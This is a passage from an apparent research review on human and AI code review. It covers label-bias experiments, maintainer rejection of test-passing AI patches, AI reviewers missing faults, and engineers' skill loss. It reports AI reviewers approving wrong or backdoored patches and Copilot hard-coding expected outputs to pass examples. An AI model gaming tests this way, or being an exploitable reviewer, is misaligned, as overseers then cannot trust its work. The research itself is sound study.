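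The Microsoft result also has weaknesses. The notice was one plain sentence, and the researchers did not check whether each participant had read it. Some clearly had, because 28 of 238 written responses to AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 responses to the other code. Every participant saw both versions of the notice, so some may have guessed what the study was about and tried to be fair. Since Microsoft sells AI coding tools, its employees may have been reluctant to rate a colleague lower for using them.

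### A junior title lowers ratings of the same code

Butler and colleagues also varied the author's job title between Level 1 engineer, the lowest rank in the study, and Principal engineer, the highest. Participants rated the author's competence 0.178 standard deviations higher with the senior title, and the code 0.148 higher. They considered the same code lower in quality, harder to read and less secure when its author had the junior title.

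These effects are small, but the effect on competence is about five times the estimate for the AI notice. Junior and senior reviewers showed the same bias. The title did not change how many comments reviewers wrote, so it may have influenced their opinions more than their checking. A smaller difference in rank would probably matter less.

Other evidence on seniority is mixed. Yabesi and colleagues found that, among university students, the author's seniority affected how long reviewers spent but not how they judged the code. Butler and colleagues suggest that students are less used to treating rank as a sign of expertise. At Google, an analysis of more than two million reviews found that the odds of strong pushback were about 2.6 times as high for junior authors as for senior ones. Some of that gap presumably reflects real differences in the code. Butler and colleagues estimate that bias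 could account for about a third of the gap, but the figure is very rough because they had to compare ratings in an experiment with behaviour at another company.

Butler and colleagues found no sign that the advantage of a senior title shrank when the notice disclosed that AI had helped, even though an engineer's title is weaker evidence of code quality when an agent wrote the code. A team worried about biased reviews may have more reason to hide job titles than to hide the use of AI.

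### Whether a label changes the decision

A reviewer can think poorly of an author and still approve the change. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues therefore asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between patches. For each of four real security holes, participants read two patches that had passed the relevant tests, picked the better one and explained why.

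The researchers then told participants that a person had written one patch and AI had written the other, although language models had written both. They told some participants that they had chosen the human patch and others that they had chosen the AI one. All of them could then change their choice.

Some participants appeared to switch towards the patch labelled as human-written, and some admitted that the label was the reason. Most ignored the label and cared more about whether a patch was correct, came with a clear explanation and preserved what the program already did. The experiment's design may also have encouraged switching, since asking people to reconsider just after telling them who wrote the code suggests that authorship should matter.

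Huang and colleagues found a stronger reaction in a 2020 brain-imaging study. According to Butler and colleagues' summary, software engineers rejected patches more often when they were labelled as machine-written. The patches were attributed to a bot working alone, whereas the Microsoft notice described a human engineer who had used AI as a tool. Coding agents now often work more like the bot, but the engineers in 2020 had much weaker machines in mind, so their distrust may not apply to today's agents.

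The most direct test of reviewers' decisions is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), an experiment with 385 participants. Participants had to accept or reject a revision, which is a small change that someone proposes in answer to a reviewer's comment. In the hotel example, the reviewer points out the faulty refund code, and the engineer replies with a corrected line that the reviewer can accept with one click. The experimenters varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the label named a human or an AI as the author, and whether the revision was correct.

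Because some revisions were wrong, the experiment could measure mistakes as well as opinions. Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex (p < 0.05). The experiment found no statistically significant effect of the label on their decisions, and no significant evidence that the label changed the effect of complexity.

The effect of complexity fits Bacchelli and Bird's finding that reviewers struggle most with understanding a change. Reviewers who can't follow the code may be less able to tell whether it is correct, or they may assume the author got it right. Either way, an agent that writes needlessly complex code could lead reviewers to approve more incorrect code, even if they don't particularly trust AI.

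In the eye-tracking study, the AI label added the most time on complex code. If that extra time helped people find faults, an AI label might also reduce wrong approvals of complex code, but the larger experiment found no solid evidence that it did. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different people, code and labels. The larger experiment could also have missed a modest effect, especially one that appears only in some conditions.

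### When knowing the source helped

One small experiment found that people performed better when they knew that AI had written the code. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 participants, most of them students, three small Java projects containing code from GitHub Copilot. The code contained 12 known bugs, and the researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes. The researchers told only half the participants that Copilot had written the code. Everyone had 20 minutes per project to check and repair it.

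The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the other group fixed 44.6% (p = 0.042). Each group had 14 people with 12 bugs per person, so these rates amount to about 97 and 75 repairs out of 168. The informed group did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one.

They also appeared to work harder. They rated their effort higher and spent longer with their eyes fixed on the screen, 254 seconds per task compared with 207. They used search and navigation tools more often to trace how the code fitted together, although the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = 0.078). Of the 14 people who were not told about Copilot, 11 said they had not realised an AI wrote the code.

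Knowing the source may have helped because Copilot made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. In one project it gave a lion feathers. In another it wrote the expected answers to the examples directly into the program instead of calculating them. This confused several participants, who looked for a special meaning in the numbers. Someone who knew an AI had written the code could have guessed sooner that the numbers had no special meaning.

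The informed group also tended to use Copilot more during the repairs (p = 0.093), so the tool may have done some of the extra work. The researchers compared many behaviours in a small sample, so some of the differences probably arose by chance. Newer agents also make fewer absurd mistakes, so reviewers can infer less from a label about what to look for.

These differences help explain why Tang and colleagues found a benefit while the Microsoft study and the experiment on revisions found no effect. Tang's participants knew from the start that all the code came from Copilot, had to repair it themselves and could run it. The Microsoft engineers read a single sentence in a description before giving their opinions. The results are compatible because people can check code more carefully without rating it differently.

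### Few of these experiments count the faults people find

Most of the experiments measured attention, opinions or preferences. Only two of the recent ones measured whether people accepted or repaired faulty code.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers measured | Did they measure success with faulty code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 | Eye movements | No |
| Acar and colleagues | 1,026 | Ratings of the author and the work | No |
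| Butler and colleagues | 447 | Ratings and number of comments | No |
| Iannone and colleagues | 125 | Choice between two patches | No |
| *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* | 385 | Acceptance of correct and wrong revisions | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | 28 | Bugs repaired, eye movements and effort | Yes |

Even those two studies did not measure how well people review a whole pull request. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares earlier research on the subject, notes that one examined decisions about individual revisions and the other how people repair code. Neither study required reviewers to notice that the real problem was in a file nobody had changed, as it was in the hotel example.

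Existing data could supply some of the missing evidence. Khojah and colleagues put faults in their files but chose not to score whether participants found them, and told participants this. In Butler and colleagues' study at Microsoft, three of the four pieces of code contained seeded defects, eight in total, so the 447 participants had 3,576 chances to point out a known fault, about half of them under an AI notice. The researchers counted the comments but did not report how many identified a defect. Distinguishing a detection rate of 70% from one of 60% takes roughly 350 independent chances in each group, so the sample looks large enough even though each person's answers are related.

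That analysis would show whether an AI label changes how many faults people find in the same code, but not whether people miss more faults in code that AI really wrote, because those faults may be different. An agent's mistakes might be easier to spot than a person's, or harder to spot because the code has tidy names and confidently worded comments. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of who wrote the code, researchers would need code by both kinds of author, matched for difficulty and seeded or checked for faults, with each piece labelled correctly for some reviewers and incorrectly for others.

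Such experiments would also need to make faults rare. Every Copilot task in the study by Tang and colleagues contained at least one bug, as did three of the four pieces of code at Microsoft. Complacency had little chance to develop when faults were so common, especially as the sessions lasted between half an hour and about two hours. The participants who reviewed CodeForgeAI's code had never heard of it before that day, so they had no record of success to rely on.

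## Experiments on what human and AI reviewers each find

An agent has usually run the tests and fixed any failures before a reviewer opens its PR, so the reviewer is useful only for catching problems the tests miss. Researchers can measure this by giving reviewers patches that already pass their tests and counting how many they reject. In 2026, one team did this with human reviewers and another with AI reviewers.

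### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The patches addressed 95 real issues (reports of bugs or missing features) in three Python projects. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores AI models by whether their patches pass a set of tests. All but 31 of the patches had passed.

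The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68%. METR treated 68% as the best score an AI could expect, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

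Some of the objections concerned style or the project's conventions. More serious ones were that the patch did not fix the reported problem, or that it fixed it but broke something else. Human reviewers reported functional faults that the tests had missed, although METR did not check whether each objection was right.

The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches, turning down about 15 of 47 that their own projects had accepted, which is a reason for caution about human judgement. If those patches were sound, the false alarm rate was 32%. Many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. They also worked without the projects' usual automated checks.

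The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and each agent had one attempt and, unlike a human author, no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The size of the gap may well be different for today's agents.

### Grading code by a maintainer's standards

FrontierCode is a benchmark that tries to capture this kind of judgement. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, launched it in June 2026. It tests whether the maintainer would merge the PR (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers write the grading criteria in advance instead of reading every patch. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, these criteria cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, cleanliness and the project's conventions, and are used alongside tests that the agent can't see.

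Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, made the tasks larger and the criteria stricter. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task. The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent should be able to work out from the request and the codebase. For example, the request may describe a bug in one place when the same bug also exists in a parallel piece of code, as with the refund error in the hotel example.

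At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. Kimi K3 scored 17.7%, the lowest of the eight models in Cognition's comparison. These four models had been much closer on the previous version, scoring between 44% and 55%. The highest score since launch is Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1%, in the comparison published with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

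A patch that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero, and the rest get a weighted score for how many criteria they meet. Fable's score of 49.1% is therefore not the share of its patches that maintainers would merge. At least 49.1% of its attempts must have met every blocking criterion, and the true share is probably higher. A person, or something else, would still need to send back a good part of what the best public models write.

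Preparing the benchmark also exposed faults that human reviewers had missed. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the PR that the project merged, and Cognition often found subtle problems when it checked those merged PRs. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in a project's code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after people confirmed it.

### AI reviewers on patches that only look right

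If people find faults that tests miss, an AI reviewer might find them too, and much more cheaply. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this in November with 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. Every patch passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The researchers then ran tougher tests, called SWE-ABS, and labelled each patch "correct" if it passed and "plausible but wrong" if it failed.

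Three models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the whole codebase, run it and write their own tests, but had no internet access and could not see the official fix. They were told to reject a patch only if it missed a requirement or had a functional fault that mattered.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches rejected (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
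|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 18 (33%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| | Medium | 29 (53%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| | High | 30 (55%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 19 (35%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| | Medium | 22 (40%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| | High | 28 (51%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 12 (22%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| | Medium | 20 (36%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| | High | 27 (49%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

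More effort helped every model, although Sonnet's improvement narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Almost all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort, while the smaller models kept improving at high effort. Opus rejected only two correct patches at each level, so the extra effort seems to have made it better at telling wrong patches from correct ones, not just more likely to reject patches. Its d′, calculated with the formula in the section on vigilance, rose from about 1.1 to 1.7, though this estimate is uncertain because it relies on only two false alarms at each level.

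Haiku at high effort caught nearly as many wrong patches as Opus at medium effort, for about 8% of the cost. However, it had more false alarms and sometimes returned unusable verdicts, which are counted as rejections in the table. The sample was too small to show whether the two settings are equally accurate.

None of the nine settings is good enough to be the only check on a codebase. SWE-ABS rejects about one in six of the Django patches that pass the original tests, so about 17 in 100 such patches would be wrong. Opus at medium effort would reject nine of those and accept the other eight, but it would also reject about five correct patches. The share of correct patches among those accepted would rise from 83% to 91%.

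Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that puts every change through an AI review of this kind, and Zhang is a member of the project. Wang declared no competing interest. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, wrote the analysis scripts, computed every statistic, drew the figures and drafted the paper, and the authors then reviewed its work. The main finding does little to promote AI review, and the researchers had publicly registered their plan for the Opus experiment before it began. The Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory.

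### Some of the wrong patches may be acceptable

The detection rates depend on whether the 55 patches counted as wrong really are wrong. OpenAI has pointed out that tests taken from PRs can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. The stricter SWE-ABS tests derive from the official fix, so they can have the same flaw.

Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels after the reviews were finished. Language models applied a set of written rules, each author checked a third of the patches, and Shen made the final decisions. The recheck changed eight labels from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. Changing labels once the verdicts are known can make the reviewer look more accurate, but the main conclusions were the same with the original labels.

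Opus also judged, for each wrong patch, whether the issue had asked for the behaviour that the failed test required. It decided that the issue clearly had for only six of the 55 patches, and had not for 32. Opus at medium effort had rejected five of the six. If the 32 doubtful patches are left out, its detection rate rises from 53% to 61%, and the benefit of more effort is no longer statistically significant for any model. No person has verified these judgements, so the real detection rate remains uncertain.

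The AI reviewers often accepted a wrong patch even though their comments described what was wrong with it. Across all the settings, they accepted wrong patches 290 times, and Shen and colleagues found that in 111 of those reviews the comments described the defect that the tests had caught. At high effort, Opus rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches and described the defect in 14 of the 25 that it accepted. An engineer who read its comments as well as its verdicts could have had a warning about 44 of the wrong patches instead of 30.

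The comments were also fairly easy to check. In 216 of 232 rejections, the AI reviewer gave a specific input and its result, or a command it had run. A person can often confirm a claim like that in a minute, which is much less work than finding the fault.

### People and ChatGPT comment on different problems

Shen and colleagues had no human reviewers for comparison. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, compared comments by people and by ChatGPT on the same pull requests. They started with 739 human comments from 40 open-source Java and Python projects and removed those that proposed no improvement, such as "thanks!". That left 447 comments on 179 pull requests. They asked ChatGPT-4 Turbo to review the same files and checked by hand whether it had raised the same points.

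ChatGPT suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as people did but raised only 10% of the issues that people had raised. It was no more likely to match people on one kind of issue, such as restructuring code, than on any other.

A low overlap could mean that ChatGPT was finding things people had missed or that it was producing noise. Crupi and colleagues read 292 of its 1,189 unmatched comments and judged about 40% of them meaningful. If that sample is representative, ChatGPT made roughly 475 meaningful comments that no person had made, while missing about 400 that people did make. It also made around 700 comments that were not meaningful, which someone would still have had to read. They concluded that AI review could supplement human review but would not save time.

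The comparison has some bias in both directions. The researchers, not the projects' maintainers, decided what was meaningful. Human reviewers may also have noticed some of ChatGPT's points and decided they weren't worth a comment. On the other hand, ChatGPT saw one file at a time, while the human reviewers could look at the whole project. Giving ChatGPT more files lowered the overlap.

ChatGPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old and, unlike the reviewers in the Django experiment, could not run the code. The 10% figure is probably a poor guide to how the best current models perform. The finding that people and AI notice different things may hold for longer, because people know things about a project that are not in its files.

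### How an AI review narrows the search

These results suggest that a person who starts with an AI review should find more than the person or the AI would alone. Tufano and colleagues tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), a controlled experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an AI-written review as a starting point. The researchers recorded more than 50 hours of the developers' work.

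The developers agreed with most of the issues in the AI review. Those who started with an AI review reported more minor issues than those who worked alone, but no more of the serious ones. They did not finish sooner and were no more confident in the result.

The recordings help to explain why. According to Crupi and colleagues' summary of the experiment, developers with an AI review concentrated on the places it marked and overlooked problems elsewhere in the code. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, where an initial suggestion has too much influence on what a person does next. Checking and writing up the AI's points took up the time that developers might have saved.

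Something similar happens even without AI. Crupi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Fregnan and colleagues, which found that the order in which reviewers saw the files affected whether they found the bugs in them. Reviewers have limited attention and give more of it to the files they see first.

In the hotel example, suppose an AI reviewer leaves three sensible comments on the new date calculation. The engineer deals with all three and feels she has reviewed the change. She is then less likely to open the refund code, which has no comments. Parasuraman and Manzey's review includes this among the errors people make with automated advice.

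The experiment had 29 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in finding serious faults. The AI reviews came from a model that is now old. A better AI reviewer would direct people to more of the serious faults, but might make them more complacent about the rest of the code.

### CriticGPT and the early case for teams

OpenAI had reported more encouraging results for human–AI teams in a 2024 paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. The company used human ratings to train ChatGPT and worried that the raters could no longer spot mistakes in the model's code, so McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out the mistakes.

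OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had just found it in a review. AI models wrote other critiques of the same code. Contractors compared the critiques, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write the kind they rated highly.

For bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than those reviewers did, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. These teams wrote better critiques than people working alone in about 60% of cases.

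So the person contributed mainly by filtering out false alarms, while the AI found most of the problems. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, by contrast, AI help did not lead people to find more of the serious issues. One likely reason for the difference is that CriticGPT was trained specifically for the job. The tasks were also easier to search, because they were short chatbot answers with faults that a critic could point to in one place. The contractors had not worked with the code for long, so they had less knowledge of their own to neglect when they had AI help.

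Later AI reviewers have tools that CriticGPT lacked, and inventing faults is no longer their most obvious weakness. In the Django experiment, even the setting with the most false alarms rejected only seven of 35 correct patches, and most false alarms across all settings described real behaviour that the official fix shared. The reviewers' larger problem was accepting code that the tougher tests rejected, which attackers may be able to exploit. Shen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Trad and colleagues in which an AI judge was right only 55.4% of the time about patches designed to introduce security holes.

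### When a second reviewer is independent

A second reviewer is most useful when it misses different faults from the first. If two reviewers each miss half the faults and their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter of the faults will get past both. If they miss the same faults, half will get past both and the second review finds nothing new.

The Django experiment allows a rough test of whether two AI reviewers miss the same wrong patches. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort missed 26 and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have missed about 13 of the same patches, but they both missed 21. Adding Haiku to Opus raised the number caught from 29 to 34, while a reviewer that missed as many patches as Haiku, but whose mistakes were unrelated to Opus's, would have raised it to about 42.

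Some of that overlap may come from correct patches that were mislabeled as faulty, which both models would be right to accept. Some faults are also harder for any reviewer to find. But both models come from the same company, and their training may have led them to miss the same faults. Shen and colleagues did not test a model from another company, so the experiment can't show how much a team would gain by using one.

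They also did not test whether a model is worse at reviewing its own code, since the patches came from many different agents, but they cite research in which language models favoured text like their own. Their results also suggest how an author and a reviewer could make the same mistake. Many of Django's official fixes were probably in Opus's training data. Given only the text of an issue, Opus could reproduce every changed line of the fix for 38 of 67 issues. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it remembered fully, compared with 27% where it remembered only part of the fix.

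Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may have compared those patches with the fix it remembered and accepted them because they looked similar, without checking the details. Fixes that are easy to remember might also be hard to review for some other reason. But if Shen and colleagues are right, an agent that writes code from memory and a reviewer that checks it against the same memory could easily agree on a wrong answer.

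A reviewer can also miss a problem because the request didn't mention it. If the hotel's ticket mentions only overcharged bookings, the agent that writes the fix and the AI that reviews it may both overlook refunds, even if different companies trained them. The engineer who remembers the refund code has information that neither of them received. An AI reviewer comes closest to an independent check when it uses evidence that the author did not, for instance by writing its own tests or searching the codebase for other copies of the faulty line.

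The human reviewer's independence is easier to protect. Crupi and colleagues recommend running the AI review after the manual one. This would let the engineer search the code before the AI's comments can steer her. She would lose little by waiting, since starting from the AI review saved no time in the experiment with professionals. However, that experiment did not compare the two orders, and an engineer who knows an AI review is coming may search less carefully.

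## Studies of whether engineers keep the skill to review

An engineer can catch a fault in the refund code that an agent and an AI reviewer both miss, but only while she knows that code and can tell a sound fix from a faulty one. She could lack that ability for three reasons. She may never have learned the skill, because an agent did the work that would have taught her. She may have learned it and then forgotten it through disuse. Or she may be a good programmer who doesn't know this codebase because she didn't write it.

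Experiments lasting hours or days have shown that people can learn less about a new tool when AI helps them, and that they know less about a program when an agent writes it for them. The evidence that people forget skills they already had is much weaker, and in software it comes mostly from engineers' own accounts. The main experiments also tested abilities that review depends on, such as debugging and understanding code, rather than review itself.

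### Learning a new library with AI

Programmers regularly have to learn new libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The 52 participants used Python every week but had never used Trio. Everyone was given written instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. Half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write complete answers to both tasks. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz about Trio without using AI.

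The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect is fairly large either way (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance, although four people, all in the group without AI, ran out of time on the second task.

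The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for people with AI) and had to fix them. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling a function without waiting for it to run, so fixing them taught people how the library works. The registered plan did not include the breakdown by question type, and there were so few questions of each type that the breakdown is only suggestive.

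Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the trial, describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Apparently, experienced engineers can also learn less when they use AI with a tool that is new to them.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

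| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
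| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or asked about concepts did about as well as the group without AI, or better. But people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may simply have asked better questions. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores. People who kept asking the AI to find and fix problems scored lowest, and a busy engineer might review an agent's work in much the same way.

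Other learning trials suggest that the effect of AI help on learning depends on what people ask for. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who requested solutions instead of hints. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, AI access raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. The people who gained had mostly used the AI to explain concepts.

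In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questioned whether the Trio experiment proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers concluded. The AI group was actually slightly faster. The experiment also covered only one library for about an hour, and participants earned a flat fee for working as fast as they could on something they might never use again. However, Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require even less from the user.

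### Knowing less about code an agent wrote

A later experiment did use an agent, and asked people about their own program instead of a library. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their code without looking at it, and had 20 minutes to add features without the agent.

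The agent users finished the first task faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Their early advantage helped them little when they had to extend the program without the agent. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse at extending it.

Agent users did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was predicting how the page would behave if someone changed a given piece of code, which is the closest to reading a diff. The experiment may therefore measure how well people remember code more than how well they judge code on the screen. But reviewers need that memory to catch faults outside the diff, such as the refund error in the hotel example.

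Careful checking seemed to help the students, but not enough to match the average of those who had worked with the chatbot. Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes automatically by typing the next request. These groups had only seven and six people, respectively, and the careful group had somewhat stronger backgrounds.

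*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) helps to distinguish forgetting from never learning. Students with AI did better on a coding task, but on a memory test immediately afterwards they scored 41%, compared with 53% for students without AI. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. The AI users had learned less about the code to begin with, rather than forgetting it faster. Twelve of the 29 AI users could not recall a single line of it, compared with one of the 26 other students.

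People might also struggle with AI-written code because the code itself is harder to follow. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI*, a two-phase study of 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

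The developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who inherited the other code took 173. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the developers with AI-assisted code. Code quality and test coverage did not differ significantly either.

This is mildly reassuring, but the second phase could rule out only large effects because it had 75 people, and Borg and colleagues had wanted at least 128. About half of all participants did not work in one sitting, so many of the times are estimates. Borg works for CodeScene, which makes the quality score that the study used. The tools date from late 2024, and nobody in the first phase handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

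More importantly for review, everyone in the second phase was new to the code, so the experiment compared how easily newcomers could work with each kind and did not test the people who wrote it. The student experiments suggest that an engineer who delegates the coding knows the code less well than one who writes it by hand, even if the code is just as clear.

Engineers may also have more code to know when they use AI. Four of the AI-assisted solutions in the first phase added more than 2,000 lines each, and one of those added 10,788. No solution written without AI added more than 660. But the typical AI-assisted solution was no longer than the typical one written without AI, so the extra code came from a few heavy users.

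### Forgetting through disuse

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they no longer practised, and some engineers believe this is happening to them. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Some may have taken that phrase to mean no checking, and others light checking. They tended to hand over tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to verify, and to keep design decisions.

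In the interviews, some engineers described what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision": checking Claude's work takes coding skills that people may lose by relying on Claude. One engineer said people used to come to understand a system by debugging hard problems by hand, which meant reading a lot of code that turned out to be irrelevant, whereas Claude now goes straight to the problem. Another said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer". Others were not worried, and one said that trying out ideas more quickly had sped up their learning. A few did some tasks without Claude to keep up their skills.

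These interviews are evidence that engineers worry about losing their skills, but nobody tested whether they had. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part. The delegation figure is probably out of date, because the best models at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Claude now writes most of the company's code, though that doesn't show how much of the work people hand over without checking.

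The closest thing to a direct measurement of forgetting comes from medicine. The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 experienced doctors. After their hospitals introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28.4%. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and two other measures of detection did not fall significantly. For software engineering, the review finds only industry usage data and self-reports, and no causal evidence yet.

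To get that evidence, researchers would have to test engineers without AI before and after they spend months relying on agents, and compare them with engineers who kept writing code. Finding the comparison group could be difficult, since 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI in an early pilot of the Trio experiment used it anyway.

### Whether engineers will still need these skills

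Some of Anthropic's staff reject the premise that getting rusty is a problem. One said the worry assumes that coding will someday go back to how it was. Others compared the change to earlier ones. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, but most now use languages that do it for them, and few people would say that losing this skill has made them unfit to review code.

This argument is convincing for details such as a command's exact spelling. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because an AI query or a web search can easily correct such errors. The argument is less convincing for debugging and judgement. Unlike a programming language, which follows fixed rules, an agent has to guess whatever the request leaves out, and someone has to notice when it guesses wrong. One security engineer at Anthropic recalled Claude proposing a solution that was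 "really smart in the dangerous way", which only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem.

Better AI could also take over much of that checking. The AI reviewers in the Django experiment accepted many wrong patches, but later models may accept far fewer. Agents can also make up for some lost knowledge of a codebase by explaining it, and 42% of the Anthropic employees surveyed used Claude for this every day. But agents can't explain what nobody has written down, such as a hotel's informal policy on refunds.

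The argument that engineers can safely let skills lapse is weakest for newcomers. One Anthropic engineer said that lost skills "could come back if they ever needed to", which may be true of someone who learned to program by hand, but a newcomer would have no such skills to recover. A senior colleague said they could judge Claude's answers because they had learned software engineering "the hard way", and that someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep growing. Some senior staff also say that juniors ask them fewer questions.

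A manager may not notice from the code that an engineer understands it poorly. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, novices who used an agent submitted code as accurate as that of more skilled students, but understood it less well.

Newcomers might instead learn by practising review. *AgentForge* (2026) describes a training platform on which novices take different roles in a team of agents. Those in the code reviewer role went through more rounds of revision than those who planned tasks, wrote patches or ran tests. This suggests that review is harder to practise than the other roles, but it doesn't show whether practice produces good reviewers. *Agents That Teach* (2026) argues that the agents themselves should help developers learn as they work. The Trio results offer some support for this, since people who asked for explanations learned about as much as those who had no AI.

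## Public repository records of review over time

Public repositories record reviews over longer periods than an afternoon's experiment, which can't show whether people check less after months of reviewing an agent's code. On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, anyone can see who reviewed a PR, when, and what they wrote. But researchers have drawn very different conclusions from these records, often because they disagree about what counts as a review.

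### What a review record contains

Many of these researchers use AIDev, a collection of PRs by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a version with 932,791 PRs from 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. This version has about twice as many PRs as the first, which appeared in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025).

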